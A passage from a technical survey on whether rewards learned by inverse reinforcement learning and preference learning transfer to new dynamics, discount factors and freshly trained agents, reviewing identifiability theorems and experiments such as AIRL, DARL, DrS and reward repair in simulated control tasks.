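In the source task, going right correctly earns 5 − 4 = 1 and going left correctly earns 0, so no expert's behaviour in this task could reveal an error in the reward.

In the target task the two transitions are swapped, so right leads to L, left leads to R, and left is now the correct choice. The learned reward still gives 5 for choosing right, and leaving L adds nothing, so the total for right is 5. Choosing left gives 0 and leaving R subtracts 4, so the total for left is −4. An agent trained on this reward therefore chooses right, which is now the wrong action.

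Adding the task reward raises the total for left only to −3, still well below the 5 for right. Carrying over only the shaping part, which is 5 for choosing right and −5 for leaving R, does not help either. With the task reward added, right again earns 5 and left earns −4. The guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies, because under the new dynamics the stored numbers are not differences in potential.

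The error disappears if the agent computes the potential from the state it actually reaches. Going left now leads to R and earns Φ(R) − Φ(start) = 5, and leaving R earns 1 − 5 = −4, for a total of 1. Going right leads to L and earns 0. The 5 is still arbitrary, but it cancels. The error therefore depends on whether the model stores a score for each state or a record of where each action used to lead.

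A reward model that takes the state and action as inputs can easily learn a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as part of the reward. In a deterministic source task, the state and action determine the next state s′, so the learned reward can contain the shaping term for any potential Φ. Skalse and Abate show that in a random task it can still contain the term's average over next states, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

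Giving the network the next state as an additional input does not by itself solve the problem. In the source data, right always leads to R and left to L, so the data do not determine the reward for going right and reaching L. The model also needs a structure that gives L the same score however the agent got there. In the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, the potential h provides this structure, but if the other part, g(s,a), depends on the action, g can absorb a potential just as well.

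Preferences can remove the ambiguity if people compare the right clips. Comparing whole episodes does not help in this example, because they total 1 and 0 under both rewards. Comparing only the last steps does help, because leaving R is better than leaving L under the true reward but worse under the learned one, which gives it −4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that, in general, comparisons between fragments of every length determine the reward for every possible transition, while comparisons between whole episodes still allow any shaping potential that is equal across the starting states. Both results assume unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

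### The impossibility result for changed dynamics

Redistribution can cause even larger errors than a stored potential. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grid on which an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other three actions slip in the same way, and the edges of the grid wrap around. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves, −1 for any of the three leftward moves and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives −1 for moving straight right but 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and the averages for the other actions also match. On a grid without slipping, the agent never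 moves diagonally, so it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

This is an instance of a general theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The theorem applies to any true reward, any source and target dynamics, and any choice of a number for each state and action. It says that some reward is equivalent to the true one under the source dynamics, but its average under the target dynamics equals the chosen number for every state and action where the dynamics differ. For each such state and action, this reward has to satisfy two linear equations, one for its average under each set of dynamics. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

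The theorem holds however small the difference in dynamics. Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 0.9 and to state Y with probability 0.1 in the source task, and with probabilities 0.89 and 0.11 in the target task. The action's true reward is 1 in both tasks. A learned reward of 21 for reaching X and −179 for reaching Y averages 0.9 × 21 − 0.1 × 179 = 1 in the source task, but 0.89 × 21 − 0.11 × 179 = −1 in the target task.

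Skalse and Abate (2023) show that if the expert's behaviour does not change under redistribution, no method can guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one under any other dynamics. All three kinds of expert meet this condition. The result assumes that rewards may depend on the next state and be of any size, and that the optimal policies must match exactly. It also applies when the learner's model of the source dynamics is wrong, for instance because its simulator has too little friction. The inferred reward may then be wrong even in the task where the expert gave the demonstrations.

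In that paper, they wrote that nearby dynamics would "presumably" give similar optimal policies, but left the question open. Their 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards, from 0 to 1, by how differently they rank policies. But however small the change in dynamics, even if it affects only one state, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour include some at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the target task.

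This worst case requires a large difference between rewards. In the example with X and Y, a shift of 0.01 in probability changes the average reward by 2 only because the two rewards differ by 200. If learned rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the same shift changes the average by at most 0.02. Any guarantee for small changes in the dynamics therefore depends heavily on a limit on the size of the reward.

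Restricting the reward to states and actions removes redistribution, because such a reward does not depend on the next state. The theorem then no longer applies, but the swap example shows that a stored potential can still make the reward misleading when the dynamics change. A reward that depends only on the state avoids both problems in that example, but it is a poor choice if the true reward depends on the action, as it does when a robot is penalized for the energy it uses.

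### Changes of discount factor and starting state

A reward learned with one discount factor can also fail with another. Suppose the learned reward contains the term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and a new agent uses the discount γ₂. The potential would cancel only if the term were γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the agent gets an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at every step.

In the three-state task that Skalse and Abate (2024) use as an illustration, an agent can go from the starting state to the last state directly or through a middle state. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, the detour gives none, and the middle state has a potential of 100. With γ₁ = 0.99, shaping adds 99 on the detour's first step and −100 on its second, which is discounted to −99, so the detour's return is still 0. If the same shaping rewards are used with γ₂ = 0.95, the second step is discounted to −95 and the detour's return is 4, so the agent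 prefers it to the direct route. With a potential below 25, the agent would still prefer the direct route.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general too. If potential shaping leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, the learned reward may have the wrong optimal policies under any other discount factor. The only condition on the dynamics is that in at least one state the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. They find the result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily and struggle to determine which one an expert used. The problem does not arise if the learner knows that only one transition in the task gives a reward, because the agent then never has to weigh an early reward against a later one. The task reward for opening a drawer is close to this case, but a shaping reward, which is given along the way, is not. A model that stores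 Φ itself avoids the problem, because the new agent can compute the difference with its own discount.

Changing where episodes start is harmless by comparison. Skalse and Abate note that if two rewards have the same optimal policies in a task, they still do after any change to the distribution of starting states. Neither potential shaping nor redistribution depends on where an episode begins. The result assumes that every state is reachable and that the learner knows the expert's policy in all of them. Noisy experts eventually visit every reachable state, so unlimited demonstrations are enough to learn their policy there. An optimal expert may never visit some states, and its demonstrations leave the reward in those states almost unconstrained. With a finite number of demonstrations, rarely visited starting states are a problem for either kind of expert.

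### Small changes after learning from one expert

The impossibility results concern whether the learned reward has exactly the right optimal policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) instead measures how far a policy that is optimal for the learned reward in the target task falls short of the best policy there under the expert's reward. The analysis assumes that rewards depend only on states and actions and belong to a class of limited size, and that every state has at least a minimum chance of being visited. The expert receives a bonus for acting randomly, so it takes every action with some probability.

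In this setting only stored potentials remain as a source of ambiguity. For given dynamics, all the rewards that such potentials can produce form a flat subspace, like a line or plane through the space of rewards. Changing the dynamics tilts that subspace. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the tilt by *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two planes to more dimensions. If θ is the largest principal angle between source and target dynamics, the policy loses at most

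(2/η) · max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ}.

Here ε̂ is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward in the source task, and D is the largest distance between two rewards in the allowed class. The positive constants η and σ depend on the bonus for randomness and the reward class.

With perfect data ε̂ is zero, but the term with the angle remains, so no number of demonstrations from the source task can remove it. The term is small when the angle is small, since sin²θ is about 0.0003 at 1 degree and about 0.03 at 10 degrees. The angle is small whenever the transition probabilities are close, although the bound that connects the two grows with 1/(1 − γ) and with the number of states. A small term is compatible with the results of Skalse and Abate because D limits how large the misleading rewards can be.

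### Demonstrations under two sets of dynamics

Showing the expert under different dynamics can remove the ambiguity instead of limiting its effect. In the swap example, call the rewards for choosing right and left at the start a and b, and those for leaving L and R c and d. A Boltzmann-rational expert's choices in the source task reveal that right is worth 1 more than left:

(a + d) − (b + c) = 1.

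After the swap, the expert's choices reveal that left is worth 1 more than right:

(b + d) − (a + c) = 1.

Adding the equations gives d − c = 1, and subtracting them gives a = b. So leaving R gives 1 more reward than leaving L, and the two choices at the start give the same reward, which is correct. The earlier learned reward, with a = 5 and d = −4, satisfies the first equation, but the left side of the second comes to −9 instead of 1. Two constants remain free, one for each step of the episode. They don't affect which choices are best, because every episode has exactly two steps and so gets the same total from them.

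For discounted tasks that never end, Rolland and colleagues earlier gave a condition under which a learner can recover the reward shared by two experts, up to a constant, if it knows both experts' policies exactly. The two subspaces of stored potentials must share only constant rewards. Researchers can check this from the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition is not enough when the learner has to estimate the policies from demonstrations. In their counterexample, the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the second of two states. In one source task, its actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, a single action in a single state changes the probability of the next state by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But an expert with so little control behaves almost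 the same whatever its reward, so the opposite of the true reward fits both sets of demonstrations nearly perfectly. In a new task where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, an agent trained on the opposite reward tries to leave it.

Their own guarantee replaces the yes-or-no condition with the second principal angle, θ₂, between the two source dynamics. The smallest angle is always zero because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. If both experts fall short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, a policy trained on it under any dynamics at all loses at most

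ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

The sine term multiplies the error by 4 when the angle between the source tasks is 60 degrees, and by about 365 when it is 6 degrees. A learned reward therefore transfers better when the source tasks differ more. A reward learned from a single expert transfers best to a task that differs little from the expert's own.

The other constants in the bound can be very large. For the standard entropy bonus, one factor is exp(2R/[τ(1 − γ)]), where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A Tsallis entropy bonus avoids the exponential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these guarantees are worst-case and may be far from tight.

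They tested the idea on a grid with wind. The agent reaches the cell it aims for with probability 1 − β, and with probability β the wind pushes it one cell further. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. They then trained new agents on the learned reward in a south wind, and in still air with the effects of the actions shifted round, much as in the swap example. Stronger wind made the two experts' dynamics differ more, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to both new tasks.

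### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If different dynamics reveal different parts of the reward, a learner may need fewer demonstrations when it can choose the dynamics for each one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that picks one set of dynamics from a fixed list in each round. The expert then demonstrates the task under those dynamics. A laboratory could easily vary an object's friction or mass, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

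They describe what the learner can find out with an *identifiable subspace*, which contains the directions in which changing the reward would change the expert's behaviour under given dynamics. In the swap example, the learner can find out only a − b − c + d from the original task, and only −a + b − c + d from the swapped task. These directions are at right angles, so demonstrations in either task contain no information about the choice that matters in the other.

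In a warm-up phase, the learner goes through the available dynamics in turn. It then uses its current reward estimate to find the dynamics that would add the most information in directions where it still knows little. Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst loss across all the available dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rate depends on the dimension of the combined identifiable subspaces, not on the number of available dynamics, although having more of them can lengthen the warm-up. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/ε̂², so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the error bound by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of about 100 in Villin and colleagues' analysis.

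The guarantee assumes a reward linear in known features and an expert with a known degree of randomness. It also requires the warm-up to take no more than half the rounds. For dynamics not on the list, the bound has an additional term for directions that none of the listed dynamics reveal. Further demonstrations cannot reduce this term, however well the learner chooses among the listed dynamics.

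Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. Each test had 10 sets of dynamics to choose from and 100 simulated demonstrations. In some tests the 10 sets all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in others some sets were close together and others were far from the rest. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new sets of dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

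| Method | Evenly different dynamics | Unevenly different dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the sets of dynamics differ from each other by similar amounts, most of the improvement comes from varying them, and clever selection adds little. Selection matters more on the uneven lists, where going through the dynamics in turn wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the last two rows, a policy copied directly from the expert did better under new dynamics than a reward learned from the same single source. Researchers often justify learning a reward by arguing that it transfers better than a policy, but here it did so only when the demonstrations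 came from several sets of dynamics.

The paper claims that active choice needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. This matches its second experiment, in which an agent earns rewards by reaching and waiting at one of three goals in a 49-cell maze. The learner could choose among 100 mazes with different walls. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when taking the mazes in turn. However, the theoretical guarantee requires a warm-up, which this version lacked. With a warm-up lasting a third of the rounds, the learner caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

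The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If the expert moves at random in an open maze, all the cells it can reach must have the same reward, which rules out many potentials that a learned reward might otherwise contain. In a physical laboratory, a human operator would have to attempt an impossible task. The method assumes they would then act uniformly at random, which they might not do. Villin and colleagues used only simulated experts and tasks small enough to solve exactly. They suggest extending the method to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features of a linear reward.

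## Experiments that freeze a learned reward and train a new agent on it

Researchers can test directly whether a learned reward can teach an agent from scratch. They first train a reward model, usually together with an agent that learns from it. They then freeze the model, train a new agent from random weights on the frozen reward alone, and score that agent on the true reward. Scoring requires a true reward, so most of these experiments use simulated tasks in which the researchers know the reward but hide it from the learner.

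### Why the original agent's success is weak evidence

Work on learning from preferences has mostly reported the performance of the original agent, which trained alongside the reward. During that training, new labels repeatedly correct the reward for whatever the agent is doing at the time. Suppose a robot arm learning to open a drawer discovers that tapping the cabinet earns a high learned reward. The labeller sees clips of the tapping and prefers other clips, so the next version of the reward model gives tapping a lower reward. A new arm trains only on the last version, with no further corrections.

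The final learned reward may also work only for an arm that is already competent. Late in training, the original arm always reaches the handle, so most new comparisons are between better and worse pulls. The new arm starts by waving in the air, and the reward model has received few recent labels for that behavior.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan, Krueger and Gleave, argues that a method whose reward cannot train a new agent has learned a policy rather than a reward. The original agent may be enough if the task never changes, but a reusable reward matters to someone who wants to train a new agent with a stronger algorithm, with a different network or for another task.

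### More training for the original agent, less for the new one to learn from

McKinney and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program generated the preferences by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward. They trained each reward model on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds.

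The researchers varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps (20,000 to 160,000 per round) and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. The 50 results per setting are not fully independent, because each group of five shares one reward.

With a larger budget, the original agents earned more true reward, but new agents trained on the frozen rewards earned less. Choosing rewards by the original agents' performance would therefore have selected the ones that were worst for retraining.

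McKinney and colleagues suggest that imbalanced data is the cause. An agent that trains longer between rounds soon runs well, and after that nearly all its clips show good running. In a training run with 8 million steps, the comparisons were concentrated on clips with high true reward, while in one with 1 million steps they covered the whole range. A reward model trained mostly on good running may fit the small differences between good clips but learn little about the transition from flailing to running, where a new agent first needs guidance.

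This hypothesis fits the two datasets they compared, but they did not report rebalancing the comparisons to see whether the failures went away. The effect was also absent from a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. Longer training there at first helped both the original and the new agents, then made little difference to either. Beyond 400,000 steps, the learned reward moved further from the true one on a measure that ignores scale and potential shaping, but the new agents did no worse. McKinney and colleagues think a small grid leaves little room for gradual decline, because the original agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

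### False positives in an unvisited room

The cause of the failures is clearer in a second grid, which has 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a two-cell gap divides it into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents learned to stay inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room.

For this task, McKinney and colleagues computed the new agents' policies directly from the frozen reward, allowing a small amount of randomness, instead of training the agents by trial and error. Poor exploration by the new agents therefore cannot explain the failures. When the reward came from a single network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The networks had given some cells in the outside room high rewards that the data did not support. The original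 agents had seldom gone there, but the new agents headed straight for the highest reward on the map.

An *ensemble* of five networks removed the failures. Each network learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalised outputs. Across 20 random seeds, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The original agents performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so comparing only them would have shown no benefit.

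Averaging works here because the networks' errors in the outside room depend largely on their random starting weights, which differ. Suppose the errors in the room's roughly 200 cells are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest error is then about 2.7 on average. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest error to about 1.2. If the true reward outside is 0 and the best cell inside has a reward of 2, the agent typically goes outside when trained on a single network but stays inside when trained on the ensemble. In practice, neighbouring cells share much of their error, but averaging still reduces the highest error.

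An ensemble cannot remove an error that all its members share. If labellers consistently overrate some behaviour, five networks will learn to overrate it too. McKinney and colleagues also warn that ensembles and less training for the original agent, which helped in their small tasks, may not help in larger ones.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learned only part of the reward. They started from a flawed reward that a person had written and learned a correction g to add to it:

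r̂(s,a,s′) = r_written(s,a,s′) + g(s,a,s′).

In a traffic simulation, the written reward is the vehicles' average speed, and self-driving cars trained on it block a motorway slip road so that no slower traffic can join. In a pandemic simulation, the written reward leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and the agent keeps strict rules in place when few people are ill. In the third task, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the written reward puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

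In every round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its attempts with those of a *reference policy*, such as one copied from a few human examples. It then updates g using simulated preferences between the two. Two penalties keep the correction small. One discourages any correction to attempts that the written reward already ranks in the right order. When the order is wrong, the other discourages changing the reward of the better attempt, so the method tends to lower the reward of the worse one, which is the right repair for a false positive. Both penalties fade over the rounds in case the written reward has other kinds of error.

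Citing the earlier failures in HalfCheetah, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents on them with three random seeds. In all three tasks, the new agents came close to the best performance. When the researchers trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance held steady in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

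That decline is consistent with a longer search finding behaviour that the repaired reward still overrates. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice is useful, but it means the insulin reward is reliable only for agents that do not optimise it too thoroughly. A stronger algorithm might reach the bad behaviour within the recommended number of steps.

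The written reward may explain why these learned rewards worked better for newly trained agents than those in HalfCheetah. A network trained only on preferences can output anything in states the data do not cover. In this method, the penalties pull the correction towards zero, which preserves much of the written reward, and that reward was at least designed for the task. The comparisons with the reference policy also keep mediocre behaviour in the data after the agent has become good. The study did not test whether either feature made retraining succeed. Removing the two penalties did make the method less stable and worsen its performance, because the correction began to reward the reference policy's poor actions.

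### A reward that depends only on the state

These tests changed the agent but kept the task the same. Fu and colleagues changed the task as well, by moving a wall or disabling a robot's legs. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), takes the reward from the function f inside its discriminator.

If f can take any form, it ends up equal to the *advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than acting as the expert would. In this setting, the advantage is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. An action that the expert chooses 90 per cent of the time scores −0.1, and one chosen 1 per cent of the time scores −4.6. This reward works well in the source task, where the expert's choices are right. If a wall blocks the expert's route in the new task, the reward still penalises every step of the detour.

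This is why Fu and colleagues separate the reward g from the potential h. For transfer, they also restrict g to depend only on the state, and they prove that under certain conditions g equals the true reward and h equals V*, each up to a constant. The new agent trains on g alone. The discarded h is the ideal potential for the source task, but if a wall in the maze moved, it would lead the agent to the old opening.

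The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. It also requires the source dynamics to link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

The last condition fails on a chessboard where the agent must move one square up, down or sideways at every step. From a white square it can reach only black ones, and from a black square only white ones, so no white square is linked to a black one. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 1 on black squares and 0 on white ones adds a reward of 0.99 on every white square and −1 on every black square. This looks like an ordinary state-only reward, and it does no harm in the source task because the additions cancel along every path. But if the agent can stand still in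 the target task, it can collect 0.99 at every step on a white square, for a total of 99. Letting the agent stand still in the source task would link the two colours and rule this reward out.

In small random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward, and new agents trained on it acted optimally under new transition probabilities. When the reward also depended on the action, new agents did only slightly better than random ones.

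The larger experiments started from experts that had trained on the true reward. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and a wall forces it to go round on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL produced agents that reached the goal consistently. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. The new agent learned to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown.

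The ant's average score over five runs was 130.3, about 41 per cent of the 315.5 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. None of the alternative methods made the ant move forwards. A policy copied from the expert by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses an ordinary discriminator, scored −58.8. An older method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps scored −44.8 with a reward for states and actions and −43.4 with a reward for states only, so restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. According to Fu and colleagues, the older method did badly even in the original task, so it had not learned a good reward to transfer.

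The restriction lowered AIRL's score in a separate imitation test on HalfCheetah that involved no transfer. AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on the action and 891.9 when it could not. The expert scored 1,811.2.

Some experiments with altered bodies test the trained policy rather than the learned reward. *oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020) compared AIRL with the paper's own extension of AIRL on an ant with one shortened leg and another with legs of twice the length. AIRL scored 134.3 with the shortened leg, close to the score in the earlier experiment, and −11.6 with the long legs, where an agent trained on the true reward scored 142.9. These tests moved the trained policy to the new body without training a new agent on the learned reward. The poor result with long legs therefore shows that the old gait did not suit the new body, but the reward might still have been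 good enough to teach a better one.

### Discriminators that forget bad behaviour

A reward learned by a discriminator can fail to train a new agent even if the dynamics stay the same. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) attribute this to always training the discriminator to distinguish the expert from the current agent. As the agent improves, the discriminator sees less bad behaviour and, like many neural networks, gets worse at what it no longer trains on. By the end of training, it may fail to tell an expert from a beginner, even though it can tell an expert from a near-expert.

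They checked this in HalfCheetah by saving the discriminator after every five rounds of GAIL. They separately trained an agent on the true reward and kept its data from every stage of training. Early discriminators were good at classifying this agent's poor attempts as non-expert. The final ones were not, and they gave poor attempts a higher reward than good ones, so a new agent trained from scratch on such a reward has an incentive to keep performing poorly.

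A similar pattern appeared in the preference experiments, where long training also left the reward model with data mostly from good behaviour. The cause is slightly different, because a preference model keeps its early comparisons, though later ones may outnumber them, while this discriminator trains on the current agent's data and discards earlier data.

Luo and colleagues propose DARL, which averages the rewards of all the saved discriminators. Saving one every five rounds for 500 rounds gives 100 discriminators. In the two-room experiment, the five networks learned side by side from similar data, and averaging them cancelled random errors, whereas DARL's discriminators come from different stages of training so that early ones can guide a beginner and late ones a skilled agent.

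The second part of the method deals with changed dynamics without restricting the reward to states. A reward that depends on states and actions can contain a potential only if the model can predict the next state. DARL tries to prevent that prediction. One network encodes the state and another the action, and the discriminator receives only the combined code z. A penalty then reduces the *mutual information* between z and the next state s′, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

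Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a neural network, so the method penalises an upper bound. A further network q learns to predict s′ from z. If q is accurate enough, then

I(z; s′) ≤ average of log q(s′|z) − average of log q(s̃′|z),

where s̃′ is a next state taken from a different, randomly chosen step. The first average is high when the code helps to predict what really happened next. The encoders learn to make the difference small, so that the code predicts the real next state no better than a random one.

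Luo and colleagues found the method sensitive to the weight of the penalty. Too small a weight leaves the dynamics in the code, while too large a weight removes information that the reward needs. A simulated robot's next state is usually very similar to its current one, so a code with no information about the next state would have almost none about the current one. With the weight at zero, a new HalfCheetah agent could learn from the reward under the original dynamics but learned nothing from it under changed ones. Saving more discriminators generally improved the results.

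The main test used four simulated robots under varying gravity. The researchers drew 20 gravity values between 5.3 and 18.0 (Earth's is about 9.8) and picked one at random for each attempt. They trained new agents on each learned reward and measured its *consistency*, the share of training updates for which the agent's scores under the learned and true rewards moved in the same direction. Random guessing would give a consistency of about 0.5.

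| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with stored data | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GAIL with a limited information flow | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

To reduce forgetting, GAIL with stored data keeps all of the agent's attempts and continues to train the discriminator on them. This raised consistency for three robots but lowered it for HalfCheetah.

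The measure uses the agents that each reward produced, which is a weakness. If an agent learns nothing from its reward, its successive versions hardly differ, and whether the two rewards agree is largely due to chance. Low scores therefore partly reflect how little the agents learned. However, the returns support the same ranking. Agents trained on DARL's reward nearly matched the returns of those trained on the true reward and learned faster, which suggests that DARL's reward still contained helpful shaping. Agents trained on the other rewards failed to learn.

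State-only AIRL did much worse here than on the disabled ant. One possible reason is forgetting, since Luo and colleagues used AIRL's final discriminator. Another is that HalfCheetah's true reward includes a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot express. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Both studies also tested only a narrow range of changes, so neither shows which method would do better on a new body or in a new maze.

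### Successful reuse on unseen objects

In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) train the discriminator to separate successful attempts from failed ones, using the task's own success signal. Unlike the difference between expert and agent, the difference between success and failure does not shrink as the agent improves. The method also stores old attempts, so examples of failure never run out.

The method also divides each task into stages. To open a cabinet door, a robot must grasp the handle, open the door far enough and bring it to a stop, and a simple check in the simulator detects when it has done each of these. Every stage has its own discriminator, which learns to tell attempts that got past the stage from attempts that did not. In stage k, the reward for reaching state s′ is

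R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s′)),

where Dₖ is the discriminator's output and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. A state in stage 1 therefore earns between 0.67 and 1.33, and a state in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. However wrong a discriminator is, it cannot make a state in one stage pay more than a state in the next. This puts a firm limit on the size of a false positive, which the preference models and discriminators in the other experiments lacked.

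Mu and colleagues learned a reward from one set of simulated objects, then used it to train new agents on objects outside that set.

| Task | Objects for learning the reward | Objects for the new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it to a goal | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turn on a tap | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

Over five random seeds, the new agents learned faster and reached higher success rates than agents rewarded only with the stage number k, which had limited success. In the first two tasks, they did about as well as agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards. For cabinet doors, the hand-written reward remained better than the learned one, but it takes more than 100 lines of code and over a month of work, according to Mu and colleagues.

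The source and target tasks had the same definition of success, the same kind of observations and the same joint controls. They differed in the shape of the object and how it responded to contact. The simulator also continued to indicate the current stage during retraining. This gave the new agents the order of the stages, so the learned part of the reward only had to guide them from one stage to the next. Mu and colleagues suggest that a reward for approaching, grasping and moving could carry over to a robot with a different gripper, where a copied policy would be useless, but their experiments changed only the objects.

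The low discount factor of 0.8 may have helped too. An agent with this discount looks only about five steps ahead, and the bound for errors in an added reward falls from 200ε at γ = 0.99 to 10ε at γ = 0.8. Such a short horizon would be useless if the only reward came at the end, but it is enough when every stage has its own guidance.

Dividing the task into stages mattered more than exactly how it was divided. In the pick-up task, widening the distance that counted as "at the goal" from 2.5 centimetres to 5 or 10 centimetres made little difference to retraining. New agents learned more slowly with two stages than with three, and they failed with only one.

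Two simplified versions of the method give the clearest evidence that the original agent's success does not show whether a reward is reusable. One still separated success from failure but dropped the stages. The other used an ordinary GAIL discriminator and added the stage number to its reward for the new agents. By the end of reward learning, the original agents in both versions succeeded about as often as those trained with the full method, but neither reward could train a new agent on the unseen objects.

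## Experiments that carry learned shaping functions across a family of tasks

An agent that solves a series of related tasks can learn a shaping function from the first few and use it to learn the next one faster. The tasks may differ in their maps, sizes or goals, so the function needs inputs that mean the same thing in all of them.

### Sensors that keep their meaning

In *Autonomous Shaping* (2006), Konidaris and Barto trained an agent on a sequence of easy tasks so that it would learn harder ones faster. Their 2005 technical report of the same name gives the example of a robot that must find a heat source in each of several buildings. The robot's map position identifies its state within a building, but the same coordinates could be next to the heat source in one building and inside a wall in the next. A temperature gauge reads higher near the source in every building. Konidaris and Barto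 therefore describe each state in two ways. The *problem-space* description, here the map position, only has to work for the current task. The *agent-space* description consists of sensor readings that keep their meaning from task to task.

The agent first learns the values of the states in one task by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then fits a predictor that estimates a state's value from the sensor readings there. It discards the table of values but keeps the predictor, which gives each state in the next task a starting value when the agent first reaches it. This is equivalent to using the predictor as a potential.

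To test this, Konidaris and Barto had the agent move a rod around a square room with obstacles until the rod's tip touched a target. Each action slid the rod by one unit or rotated it, and carried a penalty. Five beacons gave off signals that weakened with distance, and a sensor on the tip read each signal separately. In the first version, one beacon was always at the target and the other four were in random places. The agent practised in rooms of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units, and the test room was 40 by 40. The predictor stayed fixed during the test, so it used no data from the test room, but the agent still had to learn that room's state values by trial and error.

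Practising in just one room significantly reduced the number of steps the agent needed to find the target for the first time. Practising in the larger rooms helped more. A quadratic predictor was no better in the long run than a linear one. When the agent repeated the test room many times, the predictor sped up the first few episodes, but the agent took slightly longer to converge than one whose values all started at 0. Konidaris and Barto attribute this delay to overestimates that the agent had to unlearn.

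In the second version, the target had three beacons, one to its left, one above it and one to its right. This pattern is harder to learn but contains more information. Agents found the target faster than in the first version, and the size of the practice rooms no longer made a significant difference.

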